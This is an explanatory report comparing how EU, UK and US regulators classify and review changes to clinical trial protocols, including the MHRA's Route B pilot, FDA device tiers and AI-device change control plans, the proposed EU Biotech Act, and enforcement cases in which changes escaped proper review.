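Choosing "change to the primary endpoint" from a menu is easier than deciding in the abstract what counts as a substantial impact, and two people are more likely to make the same choice. But the tool can only process changes that the sponsor enters, so a reviewer has to compare the documents to find any other changes in the new protocol.

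When the new rules launched, the older part of the application system still required the old categories. The tool therefore shows sponsors which old category to select, and they upload the result as an "Amendment Tool" document.

### The Route B pilot

The MHRA tried out Route B from October 2025 to March 2026, before it became law. Its *Route B substantial modifications pilot* (2026) reports 94 registrations and 26 applications. Some companies applied more than once, so fewer than 26 sponsors used the process. Applications took an average of seven days, half the new limit.

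Under the terms in MHRA's *Route B substantial modification pilot*, staff contacted each sponsor within 14 days to confirm approval or say that a full assessment would follow, so the pilot did not test automatic approval. The seven-day average shows how quickly staff could handle a few applications from volunteers.

The MHRA describes this as much shorter than the time for a standard amendment, but gives only the 35-day limit for standard amendments, not their average time. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA* reports that the agency completed 99.9% of amendments within 35 days in the year from August 2023. Without the average for those amendments, it's impossible to say how much time Route B saved.

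More importantly, the MHRA does not report how many of the 26 applications were ineligible, how many moved to a full assessment or how many it refused. It also does not say whether anyone later found a safety problem that a full assessment would have caught. This information would show how well sponsors classify their own changes when a faster route is available.

Even if all 26 applications had been eligible, that would have been weak evidence, because by the rule of three the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/26, or 11.5%. With thousands of modifications a year, an error rate near that limit would mean that many changes went to the wrong review route.

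Monthly figures published since the law took effect don't fill the gap. In October, the MHRA (2026) reported that it was leaving out data on drug trial amendments while it considered how to align its reporting with the new rules. It did report that amendments to medical device studies took a median of six days in September, against a target of 21. Those are a different kind of application, but they show how far below an official limit actual times can be.

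### Changing what a trial is trying to find out

The Route B list includes a change to the trial's primary objective, the main question the trial is meant to answer. The MHRA can approve this change automatically in the UK, but the European Commission gives it as an example of a change that creates a new trial and needs a new application.

The likely explanation is how UK law divides the work. When researchers first seek approval for a trial, the MHRA must consider its safety and the protection of participants. The ethics committee must consider whether the expected benefits outweigh the risks, and how researchers will obtain consent. A new objective can leave the treatment and its dangers unchanged, which gives the MHRA little to assess, but it may still alter the benefits that justify the risks and what participants believe they have agreed to.

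Suppose a sponsor runs a trial to show that a new arthritis drug relieves pain better than an older one. Halfway through, the sponsor changes the objective to showing that the new drug is not much worse. Participants keep taking the same pills and answering the same pain questionnaire, but the new objective is easier to meet. Some of them may have accepted the risks of a new drug only because they hoped it would work better.

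The new objective and the new statistical design are both on the Route B list, so the MHRA could approve them without a full assessment. The ethics committee would still conduct its usual review, because the Route B process does not apply to ethics committees (HRA, 2025). The sponsor must wait for the combined decision, so Route B may save the MHRA some work without saving the sponsor any time.

Some Route B changes need no opinion from the ethics committee, and the MHRA's automatic approval then counts as the joint decision. These changes can take effect after an eligibility check, without a full assessment by either body.

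The entry for objectives is also narrower than it looks. Suppose the arthritis sponsor wanted to study joint damage instead of pain and replace the questionnaire with X-rays as the primary endpoint. The Route B list includes new measurements for an existing primary endpoint, but not a completely different endpoint. If the new endpoint was likely to have a substantial impact on the data, both changes would go to Route A.

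UK sponsors must also consider whether a modification changes the trial so much that they should apply for a new one. The guidance doesn't specify whether a new objective is enough to call for a new application. A sponsor running one trial in both the UK and the EU could therefore have to submit a new application in the EU and a modification in the UK for the same change.

### The US routes for drug trials

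When a change to a US drug trial requires a protocol amendment, the sponsor may make the change once it has submitted the amendment to the FDA and the ethics committee has approved it, in either order. The sponsor does not have to wait for the FDA to agree, but the FDA can delay or stop the trial by ordering a clinical hold.

The ethics committee's approval is therefore the main check on the change before it takes effect. The committee can use expedited review for a minor change, and OHRP's *Guidance on the Use of Expedited Review Procedures* (2003) explains how this works for research under the HHS rules. Outside experts may advise the chair or member who reviews the change, but they can't conduct the review.

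Expedited review uses fewer people, but they must apply the same criteria as the full committee, including the rules on informed consent. OHRP also recommends that each committee describe in writing the types of minor change that reviewers may approve this way. Unlike an EU or UK sponsor, the committee has no obvious financial interest in calling a change minor, although it might do so to shorten a long agenda.

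Under expedited review, a single reviewer can approve the change, require alterations or refer it to the full committee, but cannot reject it. One careless member can therefore approve a bad change, although no sceptical member can block a study alone. The committee must have a way to tell its other members which research proposals were approved through expedited review, so they have a chance to notice a mistake, though possibly after researchers have acted on it. HHS can restrict an institution's use of the procedure.

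### The three tiers for device trials

The FDA has a more graduated system for trials of medical devices, such as implants. Its rule *Medical Devices; Investigational Device Exemptions* (1998), which took effect in February 1999, sets out three tiers.

Except in emergencies, the sponsor must get the FDA's approval before making any change that does not qualify for a lower tier, as well as the ethics committee's approval where the rules require it.

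The middle tier lets the sponsor make the change first and notify the FDA within five days. It covers developmental changes made to the device in response to information from the trial, as long as they don't significantly alter its design or basic principles of operation. It also covers protocol changes that don't affect the validity of the data, the soundness of the plan, the balance of risk and benefit on which the original approval was based, or participants' rights, safety or welfare.

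The lowest tier covers minor changes to other parts of the plan, such as labelling or monitoring procedures. The sponsor includes these in its annual report, so the FDA might not learn of one for almost a year.

The sponsor makes the first decision about whether a change qualifies for the five-day notice, but it must have "credible information" to support that decision before it acts. For changes to the device, the FDA first proposed to accept only information from a manufacturer's formal design controls, the procedures for checking a design against its requirements. After manufacturers objected, the FDA also allowed animal tests, peer-reviewed literature and clinical information from the trial.

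Some companies complained that the notice added work, because it applied to changes they had previously left for the annual report. The FDA replied that companies needed the same evidence either way, and that clearer rules would spare them unnecessary applications. It had previously issued no written guidance on which changes needed approval, and some sponsors had sought approval for changes that belonged in the annual report. For instance, a sponsor might have applied for approval of any change in a device's materials. Under the new rule, it would need approval only if the new material significantly changed the design, such as by creating new risks, or changed how the device worked.

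The FDA also rejected an exemption from prior approval for changes intended to make the device safer or more effective. Manufacturers intend most of their changes as improvements, so the exemption would have covered most of the changes the FDA wanted to review.

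## Urgent changes, planned changes and changes that add up

The FDA would not exempt every change meant to make a device safer, but it lets a sponsor act before approval when someone is in immediate danger. EU and UK regulators allow the same in drug trials. EU rules also deal with changes already anticipated in the protocol, and with small changes that together amount to a large one. The EU's queue for applications affects when sponsors submit changes.

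### Urgent safety measures

When an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect a trial's balance of benefit and risk, Article 54 of the EU regulation requires the sponsor and the investigator to take urgent safety measures without waiting for approval. The sponsor must notify the member states concerned of the event and the measures without undue delay, and no later than seven days after taking the measures. UK law also lets a sponsor act against an immediate hazard before notifying the authorities.

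In US drug trials, the sponsor may immediately make a protocol change intended to eliminate an "apparent immediate hazard" to participants. It must then send the FDA a protocol amendment and notify the ethics committee. In device trials, a sponsor may depart from the plan in an emergency to protect a participant's life or physical well-being, but must report the departure to the FDA within five working days of learning of it.

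Because the US rule says "apparent", a sponsor doesn't have to prove that the hazard is real, which might be possible only after more people were injured. The EU test is broader in one respect. If another trial showed that a drug didn't work, participants would be in no new danger, but they would be taking the drug's risks without any benefit. That arguably meets the EU test, but it is hard to call it an immediate hazard.

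Suppose two people on the highest dose in the arthritis trial develop liver failure in the same week. The sponsor can stop that dose the same day and order liver tests for everyone else. It can't use the emergency to replace the pain questionnaire, because a new questionnaire wouldn't reduce the hazard.

An urgent measure can take effect well before the protocol is amended. If another application is pending, the European Commission tells sponsors to take the measure, notify the member states, and submit a substantial modification once the pending assessment is over. Hospitals could therefore follow the new dose limit for weeks while the approved protocol still contained the old one. This is probably right, since waiting would mean continuing to give people a dose that the sponsor believes is dangerous. The main protection against abuse is the notice, in which the sponsor must promptly name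 the event that justified the measure.

### Changes already in the protocol

In an adaptive trial, researchers look at the results partway through and change the trial according to rules they set in advance. They might drop a dose that works badly or recruit more people if the results are unclear. According to the European Commission, a sponsor doesn't need a new application for changes "described and specified" in the currently authorised protocol, unless the member states assessing the trial required one.

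For example, the arthritis protocol could start with three doses, each given to 20 people, and require the researchers to drop any dose at which three or more people have an abnormal liver test. If four people on the highest dose had abnormal results, the researchers would drop it. Nobody would need to decide whether this was a substantial change, because the authorities had already approved the rule and could work out its consequences.

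A protocol that let the sponsor "adjust doses in the light of emerging data" would describe a change without specifying much about it. The Commission sets no standard for how precise the protocol must be, so the states assessing the trial have to insist on precision when they first approve the trial.

Whether a change was planned can greatly affect how the authorities treat it. If the approved protocol specifies when and how the sponsor will add another treatment group, the sponsor may not need further approval. If the addition is "unplanned and unjustified", the Commission considers the result a new trial. An unplanned group with a good scientific justification presumably falls between the two, as a substantial modification.

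This gives sponsors a reason to write every change they might want into the first protocol. Member states can respond by requiring a substantial modification before a particular step. They can also authorise the trial on condition that the sponsor supplies data that do not exist yet, such as safety results needed for a later part of the trial. Supplying those data is not in itself a substantial modification, but a state that finds the data unsatisfactory can require one.

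### The FDA's change control plans for AI devices

The FDA has a similar system for medical devices that contain AI, though it covers products for sale, not trials. A significant change to a device ordinarily requires a new submission to the FDA, but the maker of software that reads X-rays, for example, will want to retrain it as more images become available. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no further submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

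Under that guidance, a plan should contain:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, including whether the software will make them automatically and whether they will be the same on every device
- a protocol for making them, which covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they would do in combination

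For example, the maker of software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might plan to retrain it every year with images from new scanners. Under the plan, the maker would release a new version only if it finds at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images. The maker would generally need a new submission to lower that threshold, since otherwise it could make any version pass by lowering the threshold far enough.

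The ordinary rules apply to any change that the plan does not describe or that the manufacturer makes without following the protocol. The FDA also expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use, so a version that also checked for lung cancer would normally be outside the plan, however well it performed.

The FDA asks for more detail than the Commission does in its one paragraph on adaptive trials. A manufacturer has to specify the change, the test it must pass and what happens afterwards. The assessment of combined effects is particularly useful, but it is a forecast made before any changes, and it covers only those in the plan.

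### Small changes that become substantial together

The European Commission acknowledges that several Article 81(9) updates, which need no approval, "can cumulate into a change" that requires a substantial modification.

A low-intervention trial tests medicines already on the market and adds little risk or burden to normal care. Adding a procedure to such a trial can be an Article 81(9) update if the extra risk and burden are minimal. Suppose participants attend six 40-minute visits, and over a year the sponsor adds four 10-minute procedures.

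| Procedure added | New length of visit | Increase over the previous version | Increase over the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep questionnaire | 50 minutes | 25% | 25% |
| Second blood sample | 60 minutes | 20% | 50% |
| Walking test | 70 minutes | 17% | 75% |
| Memory test | 80 minutes | 14% | 100% |

Each procedure alone is a modest request, but together they double participants' time at the clinic from four hours to eight, which is hard to describe as a minimal extra burden. A sponsor that compares each version only with the previous one will also see the percentage increase shrink from 25% to 14%, even though every procedure takes the same 10 minutes.

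The Commission gives no method for deciding when the total has become substantial. Its answers on modifications don't set a number of changes, a period for counting them or a version to compare them with, so the sponsor has to notice the problem on its own. The point at which the sponsor should apply for approval might be the memory test, or it might have been the walking test.

An official might not catch it either. When a sponsor applies for a substantial modification, the member state leading the assessment must consider whether the trial will still be a low-intervention one, but the sponsor in this example has never made such an application.

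The Commission's warning concerns Article 81(9) updates. Its answer on non-substantial changes, which need no notice, contains no similar warning. Suppose a sponsor extends a 40-month trial three times, by three months each time, without changing treatment or visits. Each extension is less than 10% of the trial's length at the time, so each could count as non-substantial. Together they add nine months, or 22.5% of the original length, and a single extension of that size would have required a notice.

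The sponsor's next application for a substantial modification must include these changes, but the Commission does not usually expect the cover letter to describe them in detail. An assessor might read three entries about revised end dates without being told that the trial is now nine months longer than the authorities approved.

### When a modified trial becomes a new one

Substantial modifications can add up too. The European Commission asks the sponsor to consider whether one of them, or several together, would turn the trial into "a completely new clinical trial". The sponsor would then have to apply for a new authorisation.

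Suppose the arthritis sponsor gets approval to admit people with a different form of arthritis, then to double the treatment period, and later to allow a second drug that most participants end up taking. The objective and primary endpoint stay the same, but the trial would be unrecognisable from its first protocol because it now studies a different group of people, for twice as long, under different treatment.

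The Commission's examples do not help with a case like this, because each involves a single drastic change, such as a new main objective or an unplanned new drug. Again, there is no method for adding up changes. Each assessor could reasonably approve the modification under review without asking whether the original approval still made sense.

Delay also gives the sponsor a strong reason not to ask. According to the European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (2025), authorising a multinational trial in the EU takes 113 days on average. Under the current time limits, a substantial modification that raises no questions takes at most about half as long.

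### The EU queue

Those time limits matter more because changes to the protocol have to queue. The European Commission's reason for the queue is that the documents must stay the same for everyone assessing them. Otherwise, a country could approve a protocol that had already changed by the time it answered.

The protocol belongs to Part I of an application, which the countries assess jointly. Part II covers national matters such as consent forms and recruitment, and changes to it can proceed in different countries at the same time. But a pending Part II change in any country blocks changes to Part I, as does an application to add another country. A disagreement over a consent form in Portugal could hold up a new safety test in nine other countries, unless the test qualified as an urgent safety measure.

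The Council of the European Union's side-by-side text of the existing and proposed rules lists the current limits. For a complete Part I application, the leading member state has six days to check the documents and 38 days to assess them. Each country then has five days to announce its decision, for a total of 49 days. If the leading state asks the sponsor for more information, it can take up to 31 more days, which brings the total to 80.

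Because of the queue, a sponsor may sensibly hold back a change that is ready. For example, it might need three protocol changes, four weeks apart, when every decision takes the full 49 days.

| Change | Ready on | Decision if submitted one at a time | Decision if the sponsor combines the second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 0 | Day 49 | Day 49 |
| Second | Day 28 | Day 98 | Day 105 |
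| Third | Day 56 | Day 147 | Day 105 |

The sponsor gets the third change six weeks sooner by holding the second for an extra week. But if the second change is a better safety test, participants wait an extra week for it.

Combining changes is also risky because each country makes a single decision on the whole application. One controversial change can cause the others to be rejected with it, although the authorities can recommend that the sponsor remove it. Withdrawing a pending application to make room for a more important one wastes the time already spent.

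Combined applications still have an advantage, because an assessor who sees three changes together is more likely to notice how they interact. The rules on accumulation leave it to the sponsor to notice such interactions.

### What the Biotech Act would change

Article 16a of the proposed Biotech Act would let a sponsor submit a second modification while the first was pending, provided that it concerned "distinct and independent aspects" of the application and the authorities could assess both at once. For national matters, a country that did not object within four days would count as having accepted the parallel application. For changes to Part I, a leading state that objected would have to give its final answer within 14 days of submission, or its objection would lapse.

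The Act would also shorten the time limits. The leading state would have 28 days from submission to check that the application is complete and finish its assessment, and could add 14 days if it had questions. With five more days for the decision, the maximum would fall from 49 days to 33, or from 80 to 47 with questions. The European Commission's June 2026 presentation, *Update on Clinical trials/Biotech Act*, also lists the removal of an extra 50-day phase for trials of advanced therapies, such as gene and cell treatments.

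In the example of the three changes, the shorter limits alone would bring the last decision forward from day 147 to day 99. Parallel applications would bring it forward only another 10 days, to day 89, because each assessment would be nearly finished by the time the next change was ready. If the authorities asked questions every time, parallel applications would help more, bringing the last decision forward from day 141 to day 103.

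Most of the time saved would come from the other countries in the trial, which now have 12 days to review the leading state's draft and would have three under the European Commission's proposal. At present, these countries can refuse to follow the leading state's favourable conclusion because of their own concerns about participants' safety or the reliability of the data. The proposal would remove that ground for refusal, although a negative opinion from a national ethics committee could still block the change. Sponsors would have seven days to answer questions instead of 12.

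The test for parallel applications could make it harder to spot changes that add up. Suppose one application reduces the number of liver tests in the arthritis trial, and another allows participants to take more paracetamol, a painkiller that can damage the liver in high doses. The changes are in different sections of the protocol and look independent, and each may be reasonable alone. Together they increase the risk of liver damage and reduce the chance of detecting it. The authorities would have only a few days to see the connection before assessing the two applications separately.

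Parallel applications would not eliminate all waiting. Article 16a mentions only pending modifications, so a sponsor adding a country would apparently still have to wait before changing the protocol.

A voluntary pilot called FAST-EU provides some evidence that faster assessment is feasible. The Council of the European Union reports that the pilot authorised new multinational trials in around 70 days, compared with the usual average of about 116. But these were first authorisations, so they show little about whether assessors can handle two modifications to the same trial at once, or whether three days is enough for a country to find a mistake in someone else's report.

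EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade body, has asked lawmakers to cut approval times by more than the Commission proposed, according to RAPS's *EFPIA pushes for shorter trial approval times in EU Biotech Act*.

None of this is law yet. In June 2026, EU ministers agreed their position on a related directive but held only a first debate on the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Another difficulty besides the trial rules was a proposed extension of drug monopolies, which divided the ministers, as Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reports. The Council of the European Union scheduled detailed talks on the clinical trial articles for July. The Act was still "proposed" in the notice for a 12 October event, the European Parliament Intergroup on Cancer and Rare Diseases' *Expert Dialogue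 on the EU Biotech Act*.

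## Cases in which changes escaped proper review

All of these routes depend on someone describing a change accurately and sending it to the right reviewer. Letters and case reports from US and UK regulators describe times when this failed. In some cases an ethics committee gave a substantial change too light a review, and in others researchers never submitted the change.

HHS publishes a list of the types of noncompliance that OHRP has found at research institutions. Three of them concern changes to approved research:

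- committees used expedited review, the quicker procedure for minor changes, for changes that were "more than minor"
- researchers began changes without approval
- committees reviewed changes inadequately, in some cases approving them without a complete description

The list links four letters to the finding about unapproved changes and one to the finding about incomplete descriptions. It links none to the finding about expedited review, so it doesn't show which amendments a committee wrongly treated as minor.

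### Substantial changes that got a lighter review

In a July 2001 letter to Johns Hopkins University, OHRP (2001) reported that the university's ethics committees "routinely employed expedited procedures" for changes that were not minor. OHRP had sent a team to examine how the university protected research participants after a healthy volunteer, Ellen Roche, took part in a study there and died. The team reviewed the files of more than 60 protocols. The letter gives no examples of the changes, so the committees might have been approving new doses this way, or they might have been treating borderline changes, such as adding a few participants, as minor.

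OHRP suspected that overwork caused many of the problems it found, because the medical school had only two committees for a very large volume of research. An overloaded committee has a reason to call a change minor. But sending more changes to full meetings might not have helped much. The Hopkins committees did not individually discuss most new studies at their meetings, so even a change correctly classified as substantial could still have passed without discussion.

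Hopkins later asked to amend its corrective plan so that a single committee member could approve minor changes. OHRP (2001) replied in October that it had no objection. The problem had been which changes the committees classed as minor, and abolishing the category would have given overloaded committees even more to discuss.

A later case at San Diego State University shows how a substantial change can receive a lighter review. The study tested computer-based treatments for anxiety, and the proposed change added transcranial direct-current stimulation, which passes a weak electric current through the scalp to the brain. According to OHRP's letter to the university, *February 2, 2016* (2016), the ethics committee asked how this fitted the study's original purpose and what benefit it offered in healthy people. The committee approved the change in September 2013 without that information.

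The university explained that a subcommittee including the chair had discussed the investigator's response and approved the change. OHRP replied that the research did not qualify for expedited review, so the full committee had to approve it at a meeting. The full committee had recognised that the change raised important questions, but the subcommittee then decided whether the answers were good enough. The university has since abolished these subcommittees, and the full committee now reviews every response to a proposal it has deferred.

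OHRP appears to have found this change while investigating a complaint about other parts of the study. The HHS list links this letter to two of the three findings about changes, those on unapproved changes and incomplete descriptions, but not to the one on expedited review. The case is still the most specific example here of under-classification.

### Approval before the information arrived

The San Diego committee had also approved the anxiety study itself before it had answers to some basic questions, such as how the researchers would help a participant who became suicidal and whether some of the physical measurements could cause discomfort. OHRP objected that the committee needed these answers to judge whether the risks were reasonable, and should have reviewed them at a full meeting. OHRP had raised a similar concern with the University of Iowa, whose committee frequently approved research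 on condition that the researchers made substantive changes.

Conditional approval makes sense for minor corrections, such as fixing a date on a form. But when approval depends on the researchers explaining what they will do in a suicidal crisis, the person who checks the explanation effectively decides whether to grant approval.

Full committee meetings can fail in the same way. In July 2001, OHRP suspended most federally funded research on people at Hopkins, and the university's committees began reviewing studies again. Five days after the suspension, one investigator told a committee "you don't have the whole protocol", and the committee approved the study anyway. One member thought the consent form was inaccurate but said it was "not worth holding up the study to fix it". During the review of another study, a member asked how the researchers would increase the dose. The investigator replied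 that this was presumably in the full protocol, "which I don't have with me right now".

OHRP also described a study that the committee approved even though the only person who had reviewed the documents appeared to be an investigator who was not a committee member. These were reviews of whole studies, but the same problem would arise with amendments, because a committee that has not seen the full text can't tell whether a change is minor, however well it defines "minor".

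### Changes that nobody submitted

The complaint about the San Diego State study also alleged a more basic change, that the researchers had not randomised the first 20 participants, although the protocol called for random assignment to one of two groups. According to an earlier OHRP letter to the university, *October 13, 2015* (2015), the investigator had run a pilot in which everyone received the active treatment, and remembered getting verbal approval in a brief conversation with an analyst. The investigator never submitted a modification, the university had no record of the conversation, and the analyst no longer worked there.

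Even if the investigator remembered the conversation correctly, an analyst's word could not replace review by the committee. Dropping random assignment also removes the comparison that shows whether a treatment works, so the change hardly seems minor. The case looks more like carelessness than concealment, since someone trying to hide a change would probably not have asked about it first.

The study had other gaps between what the committee had approved and what participants encountered. Researchers screened students with a telephone script that the committee did not review until OHRP began asking questions. The committee had approved an increase from 300 participants to 1,500, but the consent form still gave the old number. The university responded to the investigation with retraining, more than 35 workshops and presentations, and three new specialist staff. The investigator's office now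 logs all its correspondence with the committee.

A study at the University of Nebraska Medical Center used heart ultrasound to guide the care of elderly surgical patients. Its protocol required a safety board to meet every six months. According to OHRP's letter to the centre, *May 5, 2016* (2016), the board did not meet at all in the first three years, missing about six meetings. OHRP treated the researchers' omission as a departure from the protocol that the ethics committee had never approved.

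The Nebraska team ran its study for three years without a safety board and without asking anyone, probably through neglect. If the researchers had asked, the committee would surely have wanted a reason.

The problem was discovered partly by luck. The complainant mistakenly believed that the board had to meet whenever a participant died. While checking this claim, OHRP noted the six-month requirement, and the university then confirmed that the board had not met. The university will now add a question to its periodic review form about whether the board exists and has met on schedule. Comparing two versions of the protocol would not have revealed the problem, because the text had not changed. Similarly, comparing two versions of an AI agent's harness would not reveal that a safety check never ran if the check was still in the harness.

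A case at the University of Louisville shows how dangerous this kind of neglect can be. Researchers there were studying the drug baclofen combined with walking training for people with spinal cord injuries. Because participants may not feel an injury, the protocol required staff to stop training at any sign of one and inform the site's doctor. OHRP's letter to the university, *October 17, 2016 University of Louisville* (2016), describes a participant with continuing knee pain. Training notes from 4 September 2014 recorded evidence of a joint injury, but nobody informed the doctor and the sessions continued until 22 October. About a year later, an X-ray showed a broken tibia (shin bone).

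OHRP found that the extra sessions had risked further damage to the joint, but it did not determine that the training had caused the fracture. As in the Nebraska case, it cited the regulation that requires prior approval for changes, although Louisville staff had failed to follow the safety rule and nobody there seems to have decided to change it.

The Louisville documents were also inconsistent about costs. The protocol said training sessions would be free, but an information sheet said participants would have to pay for any routine treatment their insurance did not cover. The complainant put the possible cost at about $15,000. OHRP concluded that participants may have been misinformed. The university retrained the researchers and revised their procedures, and a new research nurse began checking the therapy records weekly. The study's federal funder withdrew its support.

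Changes can also go unsubmitted because one party assumes another is dealing with the regulator. FDA's *Angela D. Ritter, M.D* (2024) is a letter to a doctor who was both the sponsor and the investigator of a drug trial. Ritter explained that she had relied too much on a contractor, which she believed was managing the FDA paperwork on behalf of the drug's supplier. She promised to submit future protocol changes to the FDA, but the FDA called her response inadequate because it did not describe procedures to prevent similar violations.

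Even an easily measured change, such as a new sample size, can escape review. In 2002, Hopkins reminded its investigators that they needed the ethics committee's approval before changing the number of participants. OHRP (2002) accepted the reminder and a promise to document such changes more carefully, and closed the matter.

### The changes in Ellen Roche's study

Roche died after a study in which the investigators had made several undeclared changes. The official findings do not support the conclusion that these changes caused her death.

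The study, at the Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, examined how healthy lungs keep their airways open. Volunteers inhaled hexamethonium, an old blood pressure drug that the FDA had never approved for inhalation. Roche was the third person to receive it.

OHRP found that the investigators had departed from the protocol in these ways:

| Part of the study | What the investigators did |
|---|---|
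| Solution | Dissolved the drug in distilled water instead of saline, and added sodium bicarbonate from the second volunteer onwards |
| Safety test | Did not carry out the required Limulus test, which detects bacterial toxins, on each solution |
| Equipment | Changed the aerosol delivery system after the second volunteer's first dose |

The investigators made these changes without the ethics committee's approval. In its reply to the FDA, printed in *How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded* (2001), the university explained that the investigator altered the solution to make it more comfortable to inhale, following published preparations. It accepted that the investigator should have reported the change to the committee.

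A committee might well have considered the bicarbonate a minor change. The new aerosol system is harder to call minor, because such equipment can affect how much of a drug reaches the lungs. The investigators needed approval before making either change, since neither was a response to an immediate hazard.

An internal inquiry at Hopkins concluded that Roche's death most likely resulted from taking part in the hexamethonium phase of the study, and OHRP agreed. But neither attributed the death to the changes, and the approved protocol included inhaling hexamethonium. The university told the FDA that the agency's preliminary observations, which included the altered solution, "may have had nothing to do with the death".

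OHRP's criticisms of the original approval were more serious. The investigators and the committee had missed published evidence linking hexamethonium to lung damage, which a routine search would have found. The committee didn't know that the supplier had labelled the chemical for laboratory use only. It had also failed to review the study at a full meeting, although the study did not qualify for expedited review. Comparing a change with the approved protocol is of limited use if nobody examined that protocol properly.

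The investigators' most important omission may have been their failure to promptly report a possible side effect. The first volunteer had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The lead investigator attributed the cough to an infection going around the campus, and the investigators gave the drug to more people before the symptoms had gone. A report might have led the committee to stop the study. A request to add bicarbonate probably would not have, but it would have given the committee another chance to ask what was known about inhaling the drug.

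The suspension that followed covered federally supported human research at Hopkins and several affiliated institutions. Existing participants could continue only if continuing was in their best interests. OHRP later found that the medical school had completed all the required actions and greatly improved its system for protecting participants.

### Serious breaches in the UK

UK sponsors must notify the MHRA within seven days of learning of a "serious breach" of the protocol or of good clinical practice, the standards for running trials. The MHRA's *Notification of Serious Breaches of GCP or the trial protocol* (2026) quotes the legal definition, which covers breaches likely to significantly affect participants' safety or physical or mental integrity, or the trial's scientific value. This is similar to the test for a substantial modification, but the sponsor applies it after the event. A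 sponsor that wrongly treated a change as minor could therefore make the same mistake when deciding whether to report it.

In one of the MHRA's examples, a trial was giving a drug to people for the first time. After the first participant had a serious adverse event, the sponsor halted the trial and submitted a substantial amendment to change the dosing. The amendment was the right route for the new doses, but the sponsor had not notified the MHRA's trials unit of the urgent safety measure it had taken, or reported the event as a possible reaction to the drug. After further investigation, the sponsor concluded that the drug was not responsible, but the MHRA still classed the case as a serious breach.

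In another case, which may have involved concealment, monitors noticed unexplained changes to the original records of several participants that made them eligible for the trial. An audit by the sponsor found other unexplained changes. If somebody falsified the records, they in effect loosened the entry criteria without an amendment. Reading the protocol would not have exposed this, because the written criteria had not changed.

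The MHRA Inspectorate's *GCP Serious Breaches* (2019) describes a trial of an advanced therapy that had shown toxic effects. The MHRA told the sponsor to provide an assessment of benefits and risks before any more patients received the therapy, but the sponsor and an investigator decided to treat another UK patient without seeking the MHRA's approval. The sponsor had also failed to mention that another regulator had put the trial on hold.

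An MHRA medical assessor identified the breach after discussing an urgent safety measure with the sponsor. The agency then carried out an inspection and made two critical findings. The MHRA had already told the sponsor what it needed to do before treating anyone else, so the breach was not a misclassification.

Software can also change a trial without anyone intending it. In another case described by the MHRA Inspectorate, a computer system for allocating drugs gave 32 people the wrong dose. Most of them received too much, because the system failed to reduce doses as the protocol required. The supplier wrongly told the sponsor that it had fixed the fault, and the sponsor found more errors. The sponsor then had to reveal which treatments participants were receiving so that staff could check the doses by hand.

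None of these cases clearly shows small changes accumulating into a significant one. The closest example in the MHRA's guidance is the use of protocol waivers, in this case exceptions to the protocol's rules on who may enrol. One waiver might make little difference, but widespread and uncontrolled use is a serious breach if it harms participants or significantly affects the trial's scientific value.

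### What reviewers could have seen

A better rule for sorting changes can help only if the reviewer knows about them. The table groups the cases by whether the reviewer's documents could have revealed the problem.

| Case | Type of failure | Visible to the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| Hopkins: expedited review of larger changes | Under-classification | Yes, if the descriptions were complete |
| San Diego State: brain stimulation | Under-classification and missing information | Yes, because the committee had asked for the information |
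| San Diego State: pilot without random assignment | Undeclared change, apparently through carelessness | No |
| Nebraska: safety board that did not meet | Neglect | No, unless the reviewer asked for evidence of meetings |
| Louisville: training after signs of injury | Neglect | No |
| Hopkins: solution and equipment in Roche's study | Undeclared changes | No |
| UK: new doses in a first trial in people | Missing notice of an urgent measure | Partly, because the sponsor submitted the new doses |
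| UK: altered participant records | Possible concealment | No |
| UK: patient treated against instructions | Disregard of an instruction | No |

Only the expedited reviews at Hopkins and the brain stimulation at San Diego State were misclassified in the strict sense. A clearer definition of a substantial change would have helped little in the other cases, which needed checks on what researchers were actually doing.

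But these cases can't show how common each type of failure is. A colleague or participant may notice an undeclared change and complain, and complaints prompted the investigations at San Diego State, Nebraska and Louisville. A misclassified amendment has an approval on file, so few people have reason to question it. OHRP found the misuse of expedited review at Hopkins during an investigation prompted by a death.

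## What inspections and amendment counts show

No regulator in the EU, the UK or the US appears to publish the share of trial changes that sponsors misclassify. The nearest evidence comes from inspections, amendment counts, and comparisons of what researchers planned to measure with what they published. Inspections come closest because inspectors read a sponsor's files and can find changes that nobody submitted.

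### Amendments in UK inspection reports

MHRA inspectors visit sponsors, contractors, hospitals and laboratories to check how they run trials. They grade each problem as critical, major or other. Seven of the agency's inspection reports, from the *GCP Inspections Metrics Report* (2013) to the *GCP Inspections Metrics Report* (2023), cover 683 inspections between April 2009 and March 2020, with some years missing. The 2023 report is the latest identified and covers only the year to March 2020.

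None of the seven reports counts amendment problems separately. The charts in MHRA's *GCP Inspections Metrics Report* (2020) divide findings into 42 categories, such as informed consent, insurance and archiving. Inspectors could file an unsubmitted amendment under protocol compliance, the ethics committee or several other headings. The reports describe critical findings individually but show the rest only as percentages for each category, so a reader couldn't tell if inspectors had graded a misclassified amendment as major.

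The critical findings do show one recurring problem with changes, in which a company used an unapproved list of expected side effects or had no reliable check to prevent this. The last column of this table counts the inspections that found this problem.

| Year to March | All inspections | Company sponsors reported on | With any critical finding | With a critical finding about an unapproved list |
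|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 142 | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| 2014 | 125 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| 2016 | 102 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 2017 | 99 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| 2018 | 88 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 2019 | 91 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2020 | 36 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

In the last four years, the problem appeared in 11 of 42 inspections of company sponsors.

### Lists of expected side effects

The reference safety information is a list of the reactions that a sponsor already expects from a drug. If a participant has a serious reaction that is not on the list, and the drug may have caused it, the sponsor must report it to the regulator quickly. Adding a reaction to the list removes that duty for later cases, so the MHRA treats an update as a substantial change that needs its approval.

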